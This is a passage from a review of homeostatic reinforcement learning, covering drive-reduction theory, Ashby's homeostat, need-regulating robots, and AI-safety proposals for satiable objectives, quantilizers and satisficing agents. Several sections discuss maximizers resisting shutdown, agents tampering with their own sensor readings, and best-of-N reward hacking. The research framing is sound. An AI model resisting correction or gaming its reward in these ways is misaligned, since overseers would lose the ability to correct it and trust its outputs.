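Yoshida and colleagues think the theory is well supported, though Gutkin co-authored both the theory and their paper. Their main biological evidence is that nerve signals about the state of the body reach the brain's dopamine system, and that dopamine responses change with the body's needs in the way the theory requires. They also report that other researchers have used the theory to model cocaine addiction and the loss of pleasure in food and drink that can come with depression.

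Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, recorded dopamine neurons while animals responded to cues for food and water in the same session. Overlapping groups of neurons responded to both cues, but the strength of each response depended on the matching need, hunger or thirst. When the researchers artificially stimulated neurons that promote hunger, responses to food cues grew larger than in natural hunger, but responses to water cues did not grow.

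This fits the first two rows of the table of meal values, but it would fit equally well with a simpler model that multiplies the value of food by hunger and the value of water by thirst. The drive function makes a more distinctive prediction, that hunger should reduce the value of water to a thirsty animal. A response that doesn't grow isn't evidence of that reduction. One of the 2014 referees had already objected that a brain can signal metabolic information without regulating anything around a set point. The inverted-U curve for very large meals would be better evidence.

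The assumption about taste faces a stronger challenge. Yoshida and colleagues cite as support for the theory a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated the body. The study does support the idea that internal effects matter, but it is hard to reconcile with setting the value of unsensed water to zero. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, go further and argue that the critical signal sustaining the reward value of food arises inside the body, during digestion, without the animal noticing. If they are right, taste is a stand-in whose value the animal learns from what happens afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin allowed for such learning but left it out of their simulation of the birds.

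The review also says that the theory agrees with prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options, because the agent is averse to both risk and loss. It is indeed averse to loss. At a gap of 10 with the squared drive, gaining 2 units lowers the drive by 36, while losing 2 raises it by 44. But in prospect theory people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and this agent doesn't. A certain loss of 2 units raises its drive by 44, while a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 4 raises it by 48 on average. The 2014 paper instead listed the difference between gains and losses among the things the model did not yet explain.

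Some gaps are practical. An agent with several needs has to decide when to stop using the water it has found and look for food. Yoshida and colleagues say that existing methods for balancing exploration against exploitation would probably need modifying, since the rewards change with the agent's state. Laurencon and colleagues warn that learning may fail if the number of internal variables becomes very large. Yoshida notes in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (2025) that it is still unclear what kinds of learning this kind of reward makes possible.

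It is also unclear how far the theory extends beyond the body. The 2014 paper covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, which leaves out novelty and social contact. Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful, citing Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people treat financial goals as set points, and recent evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food. But if theorists may add set points as freely as Hull's defenders added drives, no behaviour can count against the theory.

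### Where the set point is

The agent in this theory is a maximizer whose best policy is to regulate, like the machine scored on closeness to 20 degrees. It is less clear where the set point is in such an agent. The agent chooses actions with its policy, which may or may not refer to H*, although H* looks like an adjustable setting in a computer simulation because the programmer writes it into the reward function.

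Changing the set point after training helps show this. If an agent has learned to keep its temperature at 37 degrees and someone then changes H* to 38, what the agent does next depends on how it works.

| Type of agent | After the change from 37 to 38 |
|---|---|
| Stored habits, based on its temperature | Holds 37 until new rewards retrain it |
| Stored habits, based on its distance from the set point | Tries to warm up at once |
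| Plans ahead using the drive function | Aims for 38 at once |

The first agent's set point is in the reward function and affects the policy only through training. Once training has stopped, the programmer could delete the reward function and the agent would still hold 37 degrees. In McFarland's terms it is goal-seeking, much like the bare heating element, although a reward function containing the number 37 shaped it. The second agent's set point is in its senses. Its policy responds to being too cold or too warm, and the change makes a body at 37 degrees register as too cold. Laurencon and colleagues' agent also senses only its distance from the set point, though it plans as well. The third agent uses the drive function whenever it acts, and only it, of the three, compares possible futures with a represented target.

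Animals seem to combine several of these. Keramati and Gutkin suggested in 2011 that responses to signals, like those of the sodium-deprived rats to the salt lever, are computed directly from the drive function, while goal-directed actions use the stored values that incentive learning updates. A habit system doesn't store which outcome each action produces, so the best it can do is multiply every stored value by the ratio of the new drive to the old. If a rat's food gap shrinks from 10 to 4, its drive falls from 100 to 16, and all its habits keep 16% of their strength, including any habit of working for water. This rough correction works like Hull's general drive.

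The brain may not store H* anywhere. Keramati and Gutkin accept that a set point can be a settling point, because we can describe any system that settles at a value as if it were minimizing a drive centred on that value. Their set point then summarizes the result of many processes. The question of representation remains, though, because their agent, unlike a marble or a heating element, regulates itself only by computing a reward. The brain must therefore produce a signal that is larger when a meal closes a gap than when it opens one. The signal could come from cells that work like the heating element, with a response that fades as the body approaches 37 degrees and no cell that stands for 37.

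An agent that plans with the drive function has an explicit goal, a low value of D, but it calculates D from what it senses about its body. The thermostat raised the same problem, because its workings don't show whether it aims at a warm room or a warm reading. The thermostat could not act on the difference, but a planner that found an easier way to change its sensor readings than regulating its body might use it.

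## Robots and simulated agents that must keep internal variables in range

In 1948 the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat, which learned to regulate itself with no reward to maximize. It changed its own wiring at random until its variables held steady.

### Ashby's homeostat

The machine had four identical units. Each had a pivoted magnet with a needle, and the needle's position determined how much current the unit sent to the other three and back to itself. Each incoming current passed through a control that set its strength and direction. Each needle's movement therefore affected the others, and the control settings determined whether the needles came to rest near the middle of their dials or swung to the ends.

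Two needles are enough to show why. Let A and B be their distances to the right of centre, and suppose that each drifts back toward the centre while the other pushes it outward twice as hard:

speed of A = −A + 2B

speed of B = −B + 2A

If both needles start 1 unit to the right, each moves outward at a speed of 1 and speeds up as it goes. Reversing the push that A gives to B changes the second line to −B − 2A. A still moves outward at first, but B heads inward at a speed of 3, crosses the centre and starts to pull A back. The needles swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts and come to rest in the centre.

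Ashby gave each unit a second mechanism to find settings that made the system stable. If the needle moved past a fixed limit, a relay triggered a stepping switch, which replaced the unit's input settings with another set that Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. The switch stepped again every few seconds until the needle stayed within its limits. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four units had 390,625 possible combinations of settings.

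Ashby called a system like this ultrastable. A thermostat is stable in the ordinary sense, since it corrects disturbances as long as its wiring stays the same. If someone wires it backwards, so that the heater works harder as the room warms, it will overheat the room and never recover. When Ashby made much the same change to the homeostat by reversing one of its connections by hand, the needles ran to their limits, the switches began to step, and after some trials the machine settled down again with different wiring. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire, which stirs only when disturbed and then goes back to sleep.

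The relay's trip point is a physical limit that someone could adjust, like the thermostat's dial. But nothing in the machine represents the wiring that works, and the machine cannot detect whether one failed wiring came closer to working than another. It also keeps no record of old solutions, so it may have to search again for one it has already found.

Random search is impractical for a large machine if all its variables must become stable at once, as Ashby recognised in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Suppose a machine has 20 variables, each with an even chance of being stable under a random setting, and tries one setting a second. If all 20 must become stable in the same draw, the machine will need about a million draws, or 12 days. If each variable can keep a good setting while the others go on searching, about six seconds is enough. Ashby concluded that a brain must be able to adapt in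 parts.

### Learning to meet a need

Reinforcement learning can use partial success in a way that the homeostat couldn't. An agent whose reward is the fall in its drive gets some reward for a meal even if it is still thirsty.

In 2006 the computer scientists George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed a motivational system of this kind for robots. The system keeps the robot's several drives on a comparable scale, so that the robot can weigh one shortage against another. Each drive's priority adapts during the robot's lifetime. A robot with few charging points nearby could, for instance, come to give charge a higher priority. They illustrated the design with a single experiment.

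*On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) starts from Ashby's model of an animal as a set of vital variables, such as water and energy, and from a similar model by McFarland and a colleague. The learning program has a body and receives signals about both the outside world and that body's condition. Yoshida (2018) derived a single reward for such agents from the probability of surviving. The agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their vital variables steady, in some cases from images.

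Unlike those agents, the one in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) had to learn to work a complicated body. It controlled its movements directly, with no ready-made action such as "walk forward". It got no reward for moving well, and learned to move because its internal state would otherwise drift away from the set point. The paper also compared several rewards from earlier studies, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best. Penalising the current drive favours the same policy in the long run, so any advantage over that penalty probably comes from being easier to learn from, since the agent is rewarded as soon as it eats.

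Laurencon and colleagues, who describe the same work, report that an ordinary reward for catching food did not produce regulation. This is to be expected, since such a reward does not depend on hunger.

The group's later agents had to regulate energy and temperature together. These needs can conflict, because a body that heats up as it moves can't keep searching for food indefinitely. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling internal states, and reports that the approach also works on a real robot. In Crafter, a simple survival game, the agent in *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* learned to forage, fight and build shelters with regulating its body as its only motive.

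A robot can also regulate itself with much less learning. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that fails if its charge drops too low or its temperature rises too high. The researchers recorded it working on another task while keeping itself charged.

These agents are hard to compare because each group built its own world and chose its own variables. *EVAAA* (Lee, 2025) offers a shared test in a three-dimensional world where agents must keep food, water, body temperature and bodily damage within bounds. The training levels get harder, adding obstacles and then predators. Separate tests put the agent in situations it never met in training, such as choosing between two resources according to its current needs or risking injury to get a resource.

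### One learner for each need

An agent with several needs has only one body, so conflicts between those needs must be resolved. In the agents described so far, the drive function does this by adding the needs together before the agent learns anything. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) instead tried resolving the conflict when the agent chooses an action.

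Dulberg and colleagues compared a single learner with a modular agent in a small grid world, with a different resource concentrated in each of four places. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 a step. It could see only the squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts. The single learner used one neural network and a reward based on all four levels. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for its own level, and took the action with the highest total score across the four. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters. The researchers tuned the discount factor to suit the single learner, so that setting did not favor the modular agent.

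Learning agents usually begin by acting at random and gradually stop. The single learner did better the longer this phase lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent hardly needed the phase, and did at least as well as the best single learners when it lasted only one step. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because the modules make each other explore. While the food module is steering, the water module gets experience of places it would never have steered the agent to.

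Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one of the levels at 20, far above any value the agents had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's other levels drifted and did not clearly recover.

Some of this difference probably comes from the reward formula, though. Both agents used the exponents n = 4 and m = 2. Suppose one of the healthy levels is 1 unit short. For the module in charge of it, closing the gap earns a reward of 1. For the single learner, the stuck level adds a gap of 15 to the same drive, and the reward becomes

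√(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

That is about 450 times smaller. Keramati and Gutkin saw it as a strength of their formula that one severe need suppresses the others, but here the severe need can never be met, and it suppresses the others almost entirely. A single learner whose drive was the plain sum of the squared gaps would still have earned a reward of 1, and testing one would show how much the separate modules contribute.

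*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, applies the idea to changing environments and suggests that it may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves. Ashby's point about adapting in parts gives some independent reason to expect modules to help.

Another option is to let the needs compete for attention. Grimbly (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, compared agents that sensed hunger, thirst and suffocation through noisy internal signals. The agents had the same total precision and differed only in how they divided it among these signals, which affected how often they survived.

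### Does anything matter to the machine?

All these programs behave as though food mattered to them. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio asked what it would take for something really to matter to a machine. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. They argued that an animal's goals are its own because it has to keep its body in a state compatible with life. Most robots have sturdy bodies and can do a job well or badly without consequences for themselves.

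In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials that could be damaged and could detect the damage. They thought that, under the right conditions, a machine that had to maintain such a body might acquire something akin to feelings, which it could use to evaluate its behavior.

Man's later work with Yoshida defines a body as vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. For example, a robot with a torn leg has more trouble reaching the repair bench. Several of the agents above don't meet this definition. Dulberg and colleagues' agents, for instance, can move just as well when their internal levels are empty as when they are full.

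An obvious objection is that a battery level matters only because a designer chose it, along with its set point and weight. Dulberg and colleagues' four levels would work the same way under any other names, and an agent trained with a set point of 9 would pursue 9 as readily as 5. Candia-Rivera (2026) recommends such designs in *Interoceptive machine framework* but accepts much of this objection. On this view, the objectives of artificial agents come from outside, and their motivation is ultimately a metaphor.

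The reply is convincing for a number in a simulation but less so for a real battery. A designer decides whether the software keeps track of the charge, but an empty battery stops the robot either way. A robot given a set point of 0% charge would soon be unable to pursue that or anything else. So a robot's set point can be wrong for the robot, whatever its designer thinks, whereas a thermostat set to 25 could only be wrong for the householder. Pointing out that the robot's set points came from outside isn't enough either, because animals got theirs from natural selection.

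However, a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once someone recharges it, whereas an animal's cells start to break down within minutes without energy. By Barandiaran and Rama's self-maintenance test, the robot is therefore much closer to the heater than to the animal, and making it out of soft material would not change that unless it could also repair itself. Failure matters even less for simulated agents, since most of them start again afterwards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reset can refill an agent's resources and rescue it from a bad situation, and calls for testing agents over one uninterrupted lifetime.

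A robot that could die might still feel nothing about it. The EVAAA team cautions against reading regulation as a sign of experience. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release on the team's 2026 paper, notes that robots already monitor their batteries and temperatures, and nobody takes this to mean that they experience them. Vulnerability might explain how a state can be bad for a machine, but Man and Damasio need a further step to show that the machine would mind being in that state.

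### Agents that share a need

An agent that acts only on its own needs has no reason to care about anyone else's. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man tested what would have to change for such an agent to help others. They extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

The first experiment is based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent has either high or low energy. High energy has a 10% chance of turning low at each step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

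Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive added to its own | Learned to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Yes |

The researchers trained each version 20 times. Both agents lasted long only in the two coupled versions. The Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The Possessor that could see the Partner's energy was more likely to pass food when that energy was low.

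The size of the drives explains the pattern. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so falling from high to low carries a penalty of 2.94. The table below gives the average reward for each choice on the next step.

| Possessor | Partner | Uncoupled: eat | Uncoupled: pass | Coupled: eat | Coupled: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| High | Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | +1.18 |
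| Low | High | +2.94 | 0 | +2.80 | 0 |
| Low | Low | +2.94 | 0 | +2.94 | +1.47 |

With one step of lookahead, coupling changes the better choice in only one row, where the Possessor has plenty and the Partner is hungry. There, any weight above 0.1 would make passing the better choice. When both are hungry, the Possessor still feeds itself first.

The uncoupled Possessor lets the Partner starve, even though that ends the run for both of them, because its reward is the change in its drive. No more changes occur after the run ends, so for a well-fed Possessor, ending the run is worth the same as staying well fed forever. An agent rewarded for each step it stayed alive would have had a selfish reason to feed its Partner.

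The result was the same when the agents had to move around. In one version, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to the Partner. In another, both agents roamed a field. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 couldn't move, and the run ended if its energy reached −1 before its Partner fed it. Accidents sometimes dropped an agent straight to −0.7, leaving its Partner about 300 steps to rescue it. These bodies are vulnerable by Yoshida and Man's definition. The coupled agents learned to fetch food for a stranded partner, but the uncoupled agents did not, even when they could see the other's energy.

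The Possessor unsurprisingly relieved the Partner's hunger, since the designers had written that hunger into its drive. The more informative result is that seeing the hunger made no difference by itself. Information about the Partner does not affect the Possessor's motivation unless the Possessor's reward depends on the Partner.

In the 2025 experiments, one agent could no longer read the other's internal state directly. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its energy. The Possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression. In the row of squares, with coupling and a trained decoder, both agents kept going for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with roughly 300 to 370 with observation alone. With coupling and an untrained decoder, they still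 kept going for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, which Yoshida and Man had not expected. The method relies on both agents having the same formula, so a Possessor would misread a Partner that showed hunger differently.

### Combining needs with a task

Most robots have a job to do as well as a body to look after. Candia-Rivera gives the simplest way to combine the two:

reward = task reward − λ × cost of internal variables being out of range

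Here λ sets how much the internal variables count. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for a serious internal failure, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a delivery brings a reward of 10 and running the battery down brings a penalty of 4. With λ = 1, the robot gains 6 overall by draining its battery to make the delivery. With λ = 3, it would lose 2, so it doesn't make the delivery, but it would if the reward rose to 20. Only an unlimited penalty, or a rule that forbids certain states, would rule out this trade.

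The navigation agent in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) has two internal variables, battery level and mission time. A penalty grows as these resources run down, pushing the agent toward routes that use less of them. Metoyer instead rewards an agent for meeting its needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and adds this to the task reward.

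An internal variable can also affect how an agent chooses without changing its reward. In a common rule, the odds of picking one action over another are e^(difference in value ÷ τ), where τ is the temperature. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent favors it by 7.4 to 1 at τ = 0.5, 2.7 to 1 at τ = 1, and 1.6 to 1 at τ = 2. Candia-Rivera notes that a low battery could reasonably push τ either way. A lower τ would help a cautious robot stick to the charging point it already knows, while a higher τ would help a robot with no known charging point search more widely.

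The EVAAA team also wants internal states to shape what an agent learns and pays attention to. A robot that has damaged a part might learn to put less stress on it, or to avoid the routes where it has had collisions. AlphaGalileo gives the example of a planetary rover that suspends its work when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, which it must do to finish the mission. A rover that planned far enough ahead would do this without a separate need for charge. A built-in need is more useful to a rover that can't plan that far ahead, or that has never run out of charge and so has had no chance to learn what happens.

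Language models can maintain an internal variable through this kind of planning. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a persistent survival game for AI agents, each character must maintain its satiety level by finding and eating food. The benchmark credits an agent with resilience if its satiety drops to 1 or below and it then restores the level to at least 30 by its own foraging. Claude Opus 5.5 earned this credit after a dip too brief to appear in the game's five-minute snapshots. GPT-6 Astra never let its satiety run out, so the benchmark did not score its resilience.

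## The case for satiable objectives in AI systems

The agents described so far keep their internal variables in range to survive, or to imitate animals that do. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has a different reason for wanting AI systems to have set points. An agent that has enough of something has no motive to take more. The idea applies to any goal for which some amount is enough, including goals unrelated to a body, such as an order for 100 paperclips.

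In a well-known AI safety thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything on Earth into paperclips, people included. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) discuss this example in the blog post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* and argue that organisms rarely behave like this. Organisms keep several quantities within a good range, and too much does damage just as too little does. Excess harms the need the animal was pursuing as well as its other needs. On this view, a designer who writes such a need as a quantity to maximize has described it wrongly.

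### The scoring rule

The agent has several objectives, each with a target and a weight, and its score is

score = −(w₁ × (target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂ × (target₂ − actual₂)² + …)

The best possible score is 0, when every quantity is at its target. The weights (w) set how much each objective counts.

Suppose an agent looks after stocks of food and water, each with a target of 10 and a weight of 1. Food stands at 4 and water at 9, so the score is −(36 + 1), or −37. Each unit of the agent's supplies raises one stock by 1. The table shows the best use of each unit in turn.

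| Unit | Best use | Gain in score | Food | Water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | 11 | 5 | 9 | −26 |
| 2 | Food | 9 | 6 | 9 | −17 |
| 3 | Food | 7 | 7 | 9 | −10 |
| 4 | Food | 5 | 8 | 9 | −5 |
| 5 | Food | 3 | 9 | 9 | −2 |
| 6 | Either (here food) | 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| 7 | Water | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | None | −1 if spent | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With 5 units, the agent puts them all into food, which leaves both stocks one unit below their set points. With 12 units, it spends 7 to bring both stocks to their set points and then stops. An agent that maximizes the plain sum of food and water gains 1 from every unit, whichever stock it adds to, so it spends all 12. It also values 16 food and 9 water the same as 4 food and 21 water, since both add up to 25.

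Squaring the distance from each target makes the agent balance food and water. If it lost one point for each unit of distance instead, the targets would still make it stop after 7 units. But with only 5 units, it might bring water up to its target and leave food at 8, because it would lose 2 points whether it was short by 2 in one or by 1 in each.

The rule is closely related to Keramati and Gutkin's drive function. With n = 2, m = 1 and equal weights, their drive equals this sum of squared gaps, so a unit of food is worth the same however thirsty the agent is.

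The designer still has to choose the weights, which affect what the agent does. If water had a weight of 9 in the example, an agent with 5 units would use one of them for water. The designer also has to choose what to measure. Pihlakas and Three Laws warn that splitting one large deviation into many small ones can hide it. If a group of ten people is 10 units short of something, the penalty is 100 when the shortfall is measured for the whole group, but only 10 in total when it is measured as a shortfall of 1 for each person.

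Satiable objectives also leave open the problem of timing. An agent that kept food and water perfectly balanced at every moment would run back and forth between the two and collect too little of both. An agent with several needs therefore has to decide how long it can neglect one while it attends to another.

Pihlakas reports using similar scoring in workforce-planning software that has run successfully for 15 years. That is some evidence that the method is practical, but a program that plans staffing has far fewer ways to do harm than a general-purpose agent.

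### The claimed benefits

Pihlakas and Three Laws expect four benefits from giving an agent objectives of this kind. One is that the agent cannot make up for neglecting one objective by overdoing another. Eating twice the normal amount does not compensate for having nothing to drink, but in a plain sum it would. If both stocks start at zero and the agent has 20 units, putting them all into food gives a plain sum of 20, the same as an even split. Under the squared rule, putting them all into food scores −200 and an even split scores 0. The squared rule protects only the objectives on the list, though, and Pihlakas and Three Laws advise designers to include everything in which an extreme loss would be unacceptable.

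They also expect the agent to rest. Once it has made its 100 paperclips and its other objectives are in range, making more can only lower its score. The incentive shrinks as the count nears 100, since the 91st paperclip adds 19 to the score and the 100th adds only 1. If each paperclip also used up 2 points' worth of something else, the agent would stop at 99, much as the heated room settled a little below 20 degrees. Pihlakas and Three Laws think an agent like this might still do serious harm to a person by accident, but would be less likely to harm whole nations. Critics doubt that it would rest, because it could keep working to make sure the count stayed at 100.

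The third benefit is lower stakes. Suppose an agent whose food and water are both at 9 is offered a plan to seize a city's food supply. The plan has a 1% chance of bringing in a million units, and if it fails the agent loses one unit of food. An agent that maximizes the plain sum would gain almost 10,000 units on average. The agent with targets can gain at most 2 points from any plan. Even if it could take only what it needed, its expected gain from success would be at most 0.02 points, against an expected loss from failure of about 2.97, so it declines.

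In the working paper *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), Pihlakas adds that lower stakes should weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. An agent that optimizes a measure less hard has less reason to find the places where the measure departs from what its designers intended. However, the rule limits only what the agent can gain and sets no lower limit on the score, so an agent facing a large deviation can still lose a great deal.

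The fourth claimed benefit is that the agent will accept interruption and correction. Simple maximizers have a reason to resist shutdown, because an agent that is off can't add to its total. Pihlakas and Three Laws give three reasons why a homeostatic agent would be different. Its designers build it to assume that its targets may change, so it gains little from planning far ahead. Once it has reached its targets, it has no strong reason to stop people from setting new ones. Its objectives can also include "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators". The agent could still offer a few honest counterarguments before complying. Pihlakas and Three Laws suggest that operators could also slow it down gradually, which may be easier than a full shutdown if people have come to depend on it.

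Pihlakas separates two kinds of tolerance. Corrigibility is tolerance of changes to the agent's own objectives, and interruptibility, in Pihlakas's usage, is tolerance of changes that others make to its surroundings. A thermostat tolerates both, since someone can turn its dial or open a window. It is less clear whether a planning agent would tolerate a new target, because if someone changed the target from 10 to 6, moving to 6 would score −16 by the old one. Pihlakas and Three Laws acknowledge that the details need working out and testing, and the 2024 working paper lists tests of both kinds of tolerance as future work. The claim about interruption is therefore supported only by argument, and it depends heavily on the assumption that designers can make an agent treat its targets as provisional.

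Pihlakas and Three Laws argue that safety measures should also be satiable, so that an AI stops checking once it has checked enough. An AI with an overriding demand for safety might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it was 100% safe. They point out that nobody would build or fund such an agent, so its caution would do no good.

### Objectives with no natural limit

Some objectives have no sensible target. A business can always use more money, and a careful planner can always add another safeguard. For these, Pihlakas borrows the economists' idea of diminishing returns, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before. One way to do this is to score the logarithm of each quantity. Suppose an agent can collect 100 coins, gold or silver. With a plain sum, 100 gold coins score the same as 50 of each. If the agent adds up ln(coins + 1) for each metal, 100 gold coins score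 4.6 and the even split scores 7.9.

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas apply a curve to each objective separately before adding the results. An agent that added the coins first and then took the logarithm would again treat gold and silver as interchangeable.

Their paper proposes several curves. One uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

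value of a gain of x = ln(x + 1)

value of a loss of x = 1 − e^x

A loss of 3 on one objective is then worth −19.1, and offsetting it would take a gain of about 194 million on another. A second option leaves the task reward untransformed and subtracts the squared deviation for safety objectives. This allows more trade-offs, since a task reward of 10 would outweigh the penalty of 9 for a deviation of 3.

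Taking the logarithm of the task reward makes such bargains much rarer. The delivery robot discussed earlier ran its battery down for a reward of 10 when the penalty was 4. If it had no earnings yet and scored the logarithm of its earnings, it would refuse any delivery worth less than about 54. With the penalty raised to 12, it would refuse anything below about 163,000, but it would still accept a large enough reward.

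Smith and colleagues tested their curves in four small grid worlds where the agent got one reward for its task and another for avoiding side effects. In one world, the agent had to reach a goal beyond some doors. It could leave the doors open behind it and arrive in 6 moves, close them and arrive in 8, or walk around in 10. Leaving a door open carried a penalty of 10, and the desired behaviour was to go through the doors and close them. Across the tests, agents using the logarithm-and-exponential curve learned faster than agents using the best earlier method, which first brings the safety objective up to a fixed threshold and then maximizes task reward. These are toy problems, but they show that an agent can learn from scores of this shape.

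A logarithmic reward can also give only a weak incentive for balance. In one test in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a language model divides 10 units at each step between two running totals, which start at 110 and 120, and its reward depends on the logarithm of each. Putting all 10 units into the smaller total gives a reward of 8.7, compared with 8.0 for the larger. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also add a separate penalty when the totals drift apart, to show the model that balanced growth is better.

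An objective with diminishing returns is not satiable. If an agent's objective is the logarithm of its wealth, each doubling adds about 0.69, no matter how many came before, so it would never stop accumulating wealth if it had no other objective. Pihlakas and Three Laws accept this, and argue that open-ended objectives become safer when combined with bounded ones that compete for the agent's effort.

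Both curves are concave, so their slope keeps falling as the quantity grows. In the longer term, Pihlakas plans to use concave scores to train both agents that learn by trial and error and language models. Stating the targets in a prompt does not seem to be enough, because the models in *BioBlue* often drifted into maximizing after many steps of sensible behaviour.

A related proposal limits how often an agent does something. Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, start from hormesis, the pattern in which a small dose helps and a large one harms. In one of their examples, an office worker ideally has five paperclips, and any more only cost money and take up space. The limit depends on the rate as well as the number, since a whole pizza eaten at once soon stops being enjoyable, but one slice every two hours stays enjoyable. Their agent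 estimates how many repetitions are safe by looking up similar behaviours in a database, and asks a human when it finds none.

### Other ways to avoid maximizing

The thermostat differed from the warmth maximizer in both its target and its method. Pihlakas changes the target, but an agent with the squared rule may still search every available action for the one that scores best. Other researchers have tried to limit the search, or to give the agent a goal it can meet without maximizing any score.

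The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing something good enough. A satisficing house-hunter sets a maximum price and a minimum number of rooms, looks at houses one by one, and takes the first that qualifies. This shortens the search but does not limit the outcome, because the first acceptable house could be far larger than the buyer needs. Researchers in AI safety often use the word for any agent that picks an action whose expected score reaches some minimum, however it searches. That definition places little limit on the agent's behavior, because the highest-scoring action also reaches the minimum.

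Quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, limit how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains the method. The designer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction.

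Suppose that one ordinary action in 1,000 is a disaster that happens to score very well. A maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of ordinary actions would choose it at most 1 time in 100, because it makes up at most a hundredth of that group. Taylor proved more generally that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour if it uses the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it uses the top 1%. This limits the risk even if the designer can't identify the dangerous actions, provided people rarely take them.

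A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the collection of ordinary actions it draws from, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when those actions tend to have very good or very bad results. They also do badly in repeated games, and one likely reason is that choices compound. Two choices in a row, each from the top tenth, can form a plan that ordinary behaviour would produce once in 100 times, and three can form one that it would produce once in 1,000.

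A similar idea is now in use with large AI models. A common way to improve a model's output is to generate many candidates and keep the one a scoring program rates highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that as the number of candidates grows, the winner is increasingly one the scorer has overrated. The study tested a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same danger in text models, where selecting more strongly for a high score can improve true quality up to a threshold and then reduce it. Its remedy is also to hedge, by balancing the score against what the model would ordinarily have produced.

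Aspiration-based agents try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximize, gives the example of fetching apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. The agent can buy one pack or two. To expect exactly 5 apples, it can buy two packs with a probability of two-thirds and one pack otherwise. In general, it mixes an action that would overshoot the target with one that would fall short. If the agent predicts the world correctly, this method provably reaches any target between the lowest and highest possible expected totals.

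An agent can meet a target in expectation even if every possible outcome misses it. The SatisfIA researchers give the example of an agent that has to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, and does so by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Usually only a few plans maximize a score, but many achieve a given expected score, so the researchers propose that the agent choose among these for safety, for instance by preferring plans with less variable results or less effect on the surroundings.

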